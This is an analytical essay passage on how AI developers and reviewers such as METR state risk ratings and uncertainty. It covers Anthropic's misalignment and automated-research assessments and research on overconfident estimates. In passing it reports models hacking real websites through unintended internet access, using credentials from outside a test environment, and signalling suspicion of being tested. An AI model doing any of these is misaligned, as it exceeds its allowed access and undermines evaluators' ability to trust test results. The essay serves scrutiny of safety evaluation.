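In 2026 Anthropic made this flexibility part of its method. Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April, was the first model it assessed under its revised policy. *Section 2*, an independent summary of that part of the system card, describes less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. One reason is that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many concrete tests. A test can rule out a dangerous capability only while models fail it, so once they pass, the company needs another argument for safety.

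An overall assessment can in principle handle uncertainty better than a threshold, because it can cover the quality of the safeguards as well as the model's abilities and need not give a yes-or-no answer. But Anthropic ends its assessments with a risk rating of a word or two, which still hides the range.

Anthropic's ratings for misalignment, which its system cards call "alignment risk", began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). A November 2026 article in the trade publication Help Net Security reported the latest rating, for Claude Mythos 5.2.

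| Date | Models | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Bowman and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
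| August 2026 | All models as of 15 July | Low | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low | Help Net Security |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept its rating at "very low", adding that the risk was "higher than for previous models". In August, it changed the rating without concluding that its models had become more dangerous.

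### Why "very low" became "low"

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it raised the rating to reflect its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It did so "even though we believed our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation".

Mowshowitz describes incidents on Anthropic's side in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This matters because much of Anthropic's argument depends on its ability to notice misbehaviour. In its report, Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

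Doubt about an argument can raise the risk even if the argument's conclusion stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. If Anthropic is 95% sure of the argument, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. If its confidence falls to 80%, the overall risk roughly triples, to about 1.1%. Raising the rating was therefore legitimate. Mowshowitz, who found several of the arguments weak, agreed that there was enough uncertainty to justify "low". As Mowshowitz also pointed out, Anthropic had rated one component, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low" on its own, so the overall rating could hardly have been lower.

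A reader who sees only Anthropic's higher risk rating can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic became less sure about them. If the models became more dangerous, the company should restrict them. If it knows less than it thought, it should also investigate, and the rating might fall again without any change to the models. Most readers will assume that the danger grew. Axios described it that way in its headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic harm. Both phrases are right about the rating, but they don't convey that Anthropic still thought its arguments supported a lower one.

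The same August report shows a clearer way to express doubt. Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as "low" and said in a separate sentence that it had less confidence in this assessment than in earlier ones.

Ratings can also mislead when compared across models. Opus 5 got "very low" on 24 July, and the August report assigned "low" to Anthropic's models three weeks later. Most of the difference between the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 ratings comes from their dates, since Anthropic found that nothing about Mythos 5.1 significantly increased the risk, but someone comparing the two cards might conclude that Opus 5 is a grade safer. In November the rating stayed at "low", which reflected neither a large improvement in one measured behaviour nor a new doubt about what the tests show. Help Net Security reported that in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or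 credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

### What the words mean in numbers

Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these ratings, and even careful readers use the words differently. In its review of the report by Bowman and colleagues, METR (2025) said it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low", but Anthropic had written "very low". METR may have meant a slightly higher risk, or it may have treated the two ratings as interchangeable, though a change from one to the other made headlines ten months later.

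Reviewers can also endorse a rating while doubting the case for it. METR (2026) agreed that the misalignment risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It also found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. A reader who sees only the rating and the endorsement would miss these doubts.

Other fields have tried to fix the meaning of such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for a probability of 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 0 to 1%. The US intelligence agencies' standard defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%. Neither scale suits catastrophic AI risk, where a 10% chance would be an emergency and the differences that matter are between probabilities such as one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. But the disagreement between the scales shows how little "very unlikely" means without a definition. In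 *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described how his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", then found that the colleagues who had agreed on those words had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

Companies have a reasonable case for describing risk in words, because nobody has a good method for calculating the chance that an AI model contributes to a catastrophe. A figure like 0.3% would suggest false precision, and journalists would quote it without its caveats. But a wide range, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 100 over the next year", wouldn't claim much precision and would show how uncertain the company is. It would also state a time period, without which a probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret. Companies could also rate their confidence in a finding separately from the likelihood of the event, as the IPCC does.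 Anthropic could then have kept "very low" in August and lowered its confidence.

### What the EU's code asks for

The most explicit official text on this problem is the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with it.

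Companies that sign must define levels of risk in advance and then use a safety margin to decide whether each risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that testers failed to draw out its full abilities, and that safeguards fail or somebody gets around them. It should also account for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Companies must explain their margins to the EU's AI Office when they justify releasing a model.

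This covers most of the systematic errors that an ordinary error bar leaves out, and it makes the company responsible for staying clear of the threshold. But the code doesn't set the size of the margin, and it lets companies give risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". In the example with an estimate of 40 and a threshold of 50, a company that should have stated a standard deviation of 10 could state 5, apply a margin of 6.4 points instead of 12.8, and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office would need to know the standard deviation and the cutoff to catch this, and a company that reports its estimates only in words doesn't have to give either. For the same reason, the AI Office would struggle to check how accurate past assessments were.

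## A case from 2026: Anthropic's claims about AI automating its research

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, and Anthropic treats automated research as one of four catastrophic risks in its risk reports. It published a claim about this risk in February 2026 and a revised one in August. METR reviewed both claims with access to unpublished material, so outsiders can compare what Anthropic said publicly with some of what it knew.

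### February: a survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as "Very low". The company worried that very fast research could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the AI systems also had dangerous goals, they might start a catastrophe themselves. Anthropic concentrated on AI research because it understands that field best and uses it as an early sign of what models could do in other fields.

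Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate research. It would once have supported this with test results, but Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

The threshold at the time concerned the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for that researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. This was a sensible question, since a model that can't do the job today might soon do it with better tools. Anthropic reported the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

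Only 11 of the 16 had chosen the lowest-risk answer at first. Anthropic messaged the other five directly and wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Anthropic also stated its conclusion more strongly in the executive summary than in the main text. In the summary, it called the model "far from" being able to fully automate research. In the main text, it wrote that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point and that the risk was low "for the time being". The second claim is weaker because a model can be neither very close to that point nor far from it. In the same summary table, Anthropic rated novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", but it did not add that qualification to its rating for automated research.

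Some of Anthropic's precautions didn't depend on whether a model had passed the threshold. Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and each report would meet the standard for models past the threshold, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments". This made a mistaken judgment about Opus 4.6 less serious.

### May: METR rejects the evidence and accepts the conclusion

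METR began its review in March and published it in May. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the reviewers would probably have disagreed with "very low" if they had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

One of METR's main objections was that the lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. All 16 employees could have ticked it while believing that the chance was well above 10%, the cutoff for adding safeguards in the previous section's example. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

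The survey's wording may also have pushed answers down. Anthropic named the safety level at stake in the title and told staff at the start of the survey that their answers would help rule it in or out. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR read summaries of those conversations and found no reason to think anyone had come under strong pressure. But checking only those answers could still have distorted the result, because Anthropic would not have found out if some of the other eleven had misread the question too.

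One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told the reviewers that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it had counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

The small sample mattered less, and the reviewers classed it as a minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample of similar staff, the five initial dissenters would give a 95% interval of about 14% to 56% for the share of all such staff who would have dissented. With no dissenters, the upper limit would still be 19%. But Anthropic would have learned little more about whether the chance was 1% or 45% by surveying 1,600 people with the same boxes.

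METR was also sceptical that employees can judge this, because of a randomised trial it ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

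The tools in that trial are long out of date, so its 19% result isn't evidence of how useful AI is now. The gap between the programmers' impressions and their measured times is still relevant. The programmers overrated AI, and if Anthropic's employees made the same mistake, their answers would have made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was, so the gap doesn't suggest that the survey was too reassuring. The trial is a reason to put a wider range around the survey result, in both directions.

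The reviewers also raised an objection that no survey could have answered. Anthropic had argued only that its model could not *fully* automate research. But if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic also hadn't explained why automation would pose risks in AI research sooner than in, say, weapons research.

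METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have that record of public use when it released the model. It had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which the reviewers found useful but not sufficient. So the rating seems to have been right, but Anthropic's published evidence did not justify it.

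Little in the review suggests that Anthropic set out to mislead anyone. Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in its system card, and it gave METR the survey questions that exposed most of the problems. It could have vetoed the review but didn't. METR expected Anthropic to correct the missing answer and to restore the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the improvements to the model's tools.

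### Summer: a new threshold

While METR was working on its review, the debate moved from whether a model could replace a researcher to how much faster it made researchers. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that the model was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

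In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that the measured amount of code its engineers contributed per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times that of earlier years. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the figure measures the quantity of code but not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to the figure and concluded that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed.

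Making researchers twice as productive doesn't make AI improve twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the difference. AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each accounts for half of the normal pace, and AI assistance speeds up only the methods. For the total to double, progress on methods has to triple:

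0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter about equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. By the same calculation, if the April estimate of four times were true, progress on methods would double and the overall pace would rise to only 1.5 times normal.

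This matters because in July Anthropic reworded its threshold in terms of the overall pace. As Cotra summarises the new version, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

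The new wording fits the risk better than the old one because progress could double while every researcher keeps their job, as METR pointed out in May. It also requires less proof, since "expects" and "plausibly" both allow Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed before it is sure. But it now requires estimating a ratio of two growth rates, and a small error in either could move the result above or below 2.

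### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the new threshold. According to The Next Web, the report was published on 14 August and covers the period ending 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, mistakenly says the rating stayed at "low". The mistake is easy to make because in February Anthropic followed its table with a sentence calling all four of its risks low.

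Anthropic had good reasons to be less confident. Its best task-based tests had saturated, and AI was doing much more of the work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the company saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software.

Whether the threshold had been crossed depended on the size of the speed-up from AI. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a more detailed private version that Anthropic gave METR. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

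The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. If that estimate had a standard deviation of 0.3 (my figure, for illustration), the chance of being above 2 would be 46%, falling to 38% with a standard deviation of 0.1. Anthropic's view that its estimate was probably too high would lower these odds somewhat, but "not yet" would still leave out information readers need. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

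By then, Anthropic's published wording had been more reassuring than the material behind it in at least four places: the missing survey answer, the omitted "modest", and the phrases "far from" and "not yet by a factor of 2". If such differences were equally likely to make the wording more or less reassuring, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. That is weak evidence of bias, and weaker still because a reviewer checking a safety case looks hardest for claims that are too reassuring. Anthropic had also just raised the rating and said it was less confident.

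### November: METR's estimate

METR published two documents on 5 November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but also called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgements are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold at a point where the danger is still small.

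The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is based on an 11-week investigation. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

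Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark scores. The estimate depends on choices in the analysis, as Brinsa and Lorica report:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
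|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR said most of the alternative assumptions in the second row fit the data about equally well, and some imply hardly any acceleration. The team's overall range includes most of these results, which makes it a better guide than the confidence interval, but it rests partly on evidence that the public can't see.

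The estimate also depended on whether unreleased models were included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems) that Anthropic had recently given an estimate of about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model. Adding the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. With released models alone, a reader could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

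METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but much less sure how much was due to AI. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its own earlier trial had given it good reason to.

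Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since describing how to speed up AI research would help competitors do the same and could increase the risk under discussion. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

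The redacted material might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. But because the evidence was hidden, outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

The range was also easy to lose in news coverage. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks. This omission made the acceleration sound more certain, whereas leaving out the uncertainty in August had made it sound as if the threshold was safely uncrossed.

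### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Anthropic itself moved away from "not yet" when it stated, in the securities filing for its sale of shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's public findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

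METR's assessment supports this reading. Its central estimate is about 2, it attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and the policy requires only that this attribution be plausible. Cotra also estimates that doubling the overall pace would now take a labour speed-up of very roughly ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. That is close to the 12 times that employees reported, though Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain and the polls are a poor measure.

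Two details of the threshold leave room for Anthropic's more cautious wording. The first is how to count acceleration that isn't due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times, which on a strict reading falls short of the threshold. The second is the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the *fastest* sustained period before AI contributed much, while METR compared it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. But AI was already helping a little in 2025, so the old pace may include some acceleration from AI.

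METR's "plausible" is less satisfying than "not yet" or "already crossed", but it fits a range from 1.3 to 3 much better. The estimate is too close to the threshold for the public evidence to support either of the more definite answers well.

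## Why confident estimates are rewarded: models and experiments

Listeners know how wide a range is as soon as they hear it, but they find out later, if ever, whether it contained the truth. A speaker who gives too narrow a range therefore immediately gets credit for being definite, and may never be penalized for being wrong. Yaniv and Foster pointed out this difference in timing in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997). Most of the evidence on how audiences and experts respond to it comes from student volunteers, economic forecasters and mathematical models. This evidence shows what such incentives can do, but it is only indirect evidence about AI companies.

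### A narrow wrong answer or a wide right one

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which people ranked estimates of uncertain quantities. In one case, respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They knew the correct answer was 159, which only the wide range contained, but 90% preferred the narrow one.

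That preference isn't foolish. Someone who plans on 145 will be off by 14, while someone who hears "50 to 300" can hardly plan at all. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people trade accuracy against informativeness, and proposed a formula for how bad an estimate seems:

L = |t − m|/g + α ln(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. The first term divides the error by the width, so the same error counts more against a narrower range. The second term penalizes vagueness, and α sets the size of the penalty. *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison* (Isengildina and Mattos, 2015) reports that Yaniv and Foster put α at 0.74. The narrow United Nations estimate then scores 14/10 + 0.74 × ln 10, or 3.1, and the wide one scores 16/250 + 0.74 × ln 250, or 4.1. Lower scores are better, so the formula correctly ranks the narrow estimate first.

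If audiences judge this way, the range they like best is much narrower than an honest 90% interval. Suppose a speaker's belief about some quantity follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10. The average miss is then about 8, and expected L is lowest when the width equals the average miss divided by α, or 10.8. That range, plus or minus 5.4, would contain the truth only 41% of the time. A 90% interval has to be plus or minus 16.4, three times as wide.

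People often give ranges about this narrow. In one of their 1997 studies, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions, and the intervals contained the answer 43% of the time. The median respondent would have had to make their intervals 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The close match with 41% is partly luck, since real errors don't follow a normal curve, but the same tradeoff could explain both figures.

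Yaniv and Foster suggest that people choose the width of a range to signal roughly how large an error to expect, as they would in conversation. The widths were informative, since respondents tended to make larger errors when they gave wider ranges. On this account, speakers aren't trying to mislead anyone, and the mistake comes from reading a conversational range as a 95% interval. This explanation is relevant to ranges that rest on expert judgement, but it doesn't excuse an interval that a company calculated from test scores and labelled "95%".

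An early paper by the same researchers, *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), brings in the speaker's reputation. Respondents imagined being a senator who had asked two aides how much the federal government spent on education in 1987. One aide said $20 to $40 billion and the other said $18 to $20 billion. The correct answer was $22.5 billion, and respondents chose which aide they would rather consult in future. With α at 0.74, the formula favours the aide who was wrong, with a score of 2.3 against 2.6 (lower is better). Across the questions in the study, respondents' choices followed the model's predictions.

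Accuracy counted for more when Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students how much they would pay for forecasts of a share price. The students offered about $4 more for a forecast whose range contained the eventual price, and $2.46 less for each extra dollar of width. But they knew the eventual price when they chose, whereas a real customer buying a forecast can see how wide the range is but not whether it will contain the price.

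*How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) found that consumers have more confidence in estimates stated in finer units. OpenAI's 78.05% for Astra similarly looks more precise than it is, because it is given to two decimal places when each of the 41 bugs in that test is worth 2.4 percentage points.

Speakers also seem to feel pressure to be informative even when they know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. Those who knew little often gave answers that were more precise than their own confidence justified. When "don't know" was an available answer, people could use it to avoid the conflict between being informative and being confident in their answer.

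### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact conclusions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. His paper *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011) sorts the practice into six types. A conventional certitude is a number that everyone accepts although it may be wrong. Duelling certitudes are contradictory exact answers that rival analysts reach from different assumptions. Analysts may also choose assumptions to reach a conclusion they already wanted, extrapolate further than the data allow, or make errors of logic. The sixth type is media overreach, which is premature or exaggerated reporting of the research.

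Manski's main example of a conventional certitude comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how proposed US laws would affect the federal deficit. In 2017 it estimated that a health care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The CBO wrote that its estimates were uncertain because the responses of states, employers, insurers and patients were hard to predict, but it gave no range. The economist Alan Auerbach had written that for similar estimates of tax changes, an honest analyst could often report a number half or twice as large as the published one.

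*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) collects explanations for why analysts overstate certainty. A former director of the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to be very displeased if the office expressed uncertainty about its official predictions. The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that statistical agencies feared losing funding if they raised too many doubts about their own figures. In 1988, when Manski presented a method that produces ranges, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that clients need a single number.

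These are anecdotes, and Manski knows of no systematic study behind them. Manski instead examines whether false certainty could benefit the audience. One defence of it is that the public can't cope with uncertainty. Manski replies that clinical intolerance of uncertainty is rare, since at most about 7% of people ever have the anxiety disorder that includes it. This reply is weak because many people without a disorder may still dislike a vague answer. Manski makes a better point that experiments on overconfidence don't show that people need complete certainty, since people in them usually express some doubt, though less than they should.

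A second defence is that certainty simplifies decisions, because a decision-maker can assume one scenario is true and choose the best option for it. Manski finds a limited case for this. If outcomes are scored from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the decision-maker is 95% sure of the scenario, ignoring the other scenarios doesn't worsen the choice as long as the best option beats the runner-up by more than about 0.05 in the assumed one. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, however, ordinary options such as releasing a model now or in a month will usually differ by much less than that, so ignoring the other scenarios could lead to a worse choice. Someone who treats a scenario as certain also has no reason to pay for more research.

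The third defence is that groups sometimes need to agree on a number. Manski accepts this for accounting. The US needs a single population figure for each state to divide seats in the House of Representatives. A company deciding whether to apply safeguards similarly has to act on one answer. But the Census Bureau can supply the population figures and still publish how far off they might be.

### How concern for reputation distorts a forecast

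Experts may distort their reports even when their audience wants the truth and they have no stake in its decision. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows how this can happen when experts want to look well informed.

1. The expert has private evidence that points to 70. If this evidence is exactly as reliable as the shared expectation, the expert's best estimate is halfway between them, at 60.
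2. The audience hears the forecast and later sees the outcome. It wants to know how good the expert's evidence was. If it trusts the expert to be honest, it will work backwards from a forecast of 60 to evidence of 70, and will be impressed if the outcome is close to 70.
3. The expert, however, expects an outcome near 60, and so would like the audience to think that the evidence pointed to 60. An honest expert with that evidence would have forecast 55, so this expert says 55.

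The trick stops working once the audience expects it. But full honesty isn't stable either, because an audience that trusted the expert completely would tempt the expert to use the trick again. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that only vaguer communication is stable. In their simplest example, the expert just says "high" or "low", so evidence of 52 and evidence of 90 produce the same report. Their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), concludes that the expert can credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. A verdict of "below threshold" also leaves out the strength of the evidence, though safety frameworks give companies a more ordinary reason to issue such verdicts.

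The expert in this example moves towards the consensus, but experts exaggerate when they know how able they are. Better-informed experts have reason to move further from the consensus, so an expert who wants to look able may do the same without the evidence to justify it. A contest with a single prize for the most accurate forecast also encourages exaggeration. Fewer rivals make extreme forecasts, so an expert who makes one and turns out to be right shares the prize with fewer people.

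| What the audience rewards | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Small errors, under a rule fixed in advance | 60 |
| Good private evidence, if the audience expects honesty | 55 |
| The closest forecast among very many | about 62 |

In the contest, the expert behaves like an honest forecaster whose evidence is 1.6 times as precise as the expert's own. This comes closest to understating uncertainty, although experts in these models report a single number, not a range.

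Studies of real forecasters fit the contest model better. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work showing that high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, as exaggeration would predict. A laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, gives the reputation model some support. Participants who wanted to seem well informed were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This fits the theory, because experts have less reason to move their reports toward a shared expectation when that expectation is weak.

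*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models when an expert will admit ignorance. In the model, incompetent experts never know the answer, and competent ones know it only if the question is answerable. If half of all experts are competent, half of all questions are answerable, and everyone is honest, then a third of those who say "I don't know" are competent, because incompetent experts say it every time and competent ones only half the time. If an ignorant expert instead guesses on a yes-or-no question, the guess has a 50% chance of being right, in which case the audience will believe the expert is competent. On average, guessing is better for the expert's reputation than admitting ignorance, even if the audience assumes that everyone who answers wrongly is incompetent.

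Checking whether experts were right is therefore not enough to make them honest, but Backus and Little show that checking whether the question was answerable can help. A competent expert can tell when a question is unanswerable, and risks looking incompetent by answering it anyway. Readers who understood the cheating problem in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had reason to trust METR more for warning against its own estimates, but readers who knew nothing about it might only have noticed that METR had failed to produce a firm number.

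### When silence should count as bad news

Economists also have a well-known argument that audiences can force companies to disclose the truth. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. It applies to information that a company can prove but may choose to withhold, such as the error bar on a test score.

Suppose ten companies have standard errors of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points. If a company publishes no error bar, readers at first assume its standard error is the average, 5.5. The five companies with standard errors of 5 or less look better if they publish. Once they do, the average among the silent companies is 8, so those with 6 and 7 publish too. The average rises to 9 and the company with 8 publishes, followed by the one with 9. Only one company is still silent, and readers can infer that its standard error is 10. If audiences reasoned this way, companies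 would gain nothing by leaving out an error bar.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this reasoning in a laboratory. A sender had information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. Senders' expectations of how receivers would behave were accurate on average, so those who stayed silent were exploiting a mistake that receivers did make.

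Without repeated feedback, many receivers did not become sceptical enough. People who read system cards get little such feedback. They rarely learn how wide a missing error bar would have been, so they have few chances to discover that they were too trusting. A VoxEU column on this research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what non-disclosure means.

Grossman and Milgrom's argument also requires readers to know that the company has the information. If they can't tell whether it ever calculated an error bar, its silence might only mean that it neglected to. That excuse is realistic in AI research, where Bean and colleagues found the same omission in most benchmark papers. It is even harder to get companies to disclose systematic error, because they may not know how large it is and couldn't easily prove it to outsiders if they did.

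### How much trust a range costs

Speakers may also leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does, in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read short news-style texts, some on contested subjects such as climate change and immigration. Some versions expressed uncertainty in words and others gave a numerical range.

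Readers noticed the uncertainty, but numerical ranges reduced their trust only slightly, while verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. Readers' existing views on a subject affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. If this carries over to system cards, a company that writes "with some uncertainty" will lose more trust than one that gives a numerical range, while telling readers less.

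Very wide ranges might reduce trust more. A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, notes that some research has found less trust in such ranges, while a similar experiment found that people did not react to the size of the range. It also found that responses varied between countries. This evidence is least settled for very wide ranges, so it is unclear how people would respond to a company that said its risk was "between one in 10,000 and one in 100".

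The experiments measured the trust of ordinary readers. An investor choosing between companies, or an official who has to approve a release, may react differently. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, discusses officials who want to hear "safe" or "not safe" rather than a probability. It explains that "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once officials define that level, scientists can give a plain yes or no without hiding anything. Capability thresholds could work the same way if companies stated how sure they had to be that a model was below one.

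### Paying for an honest range

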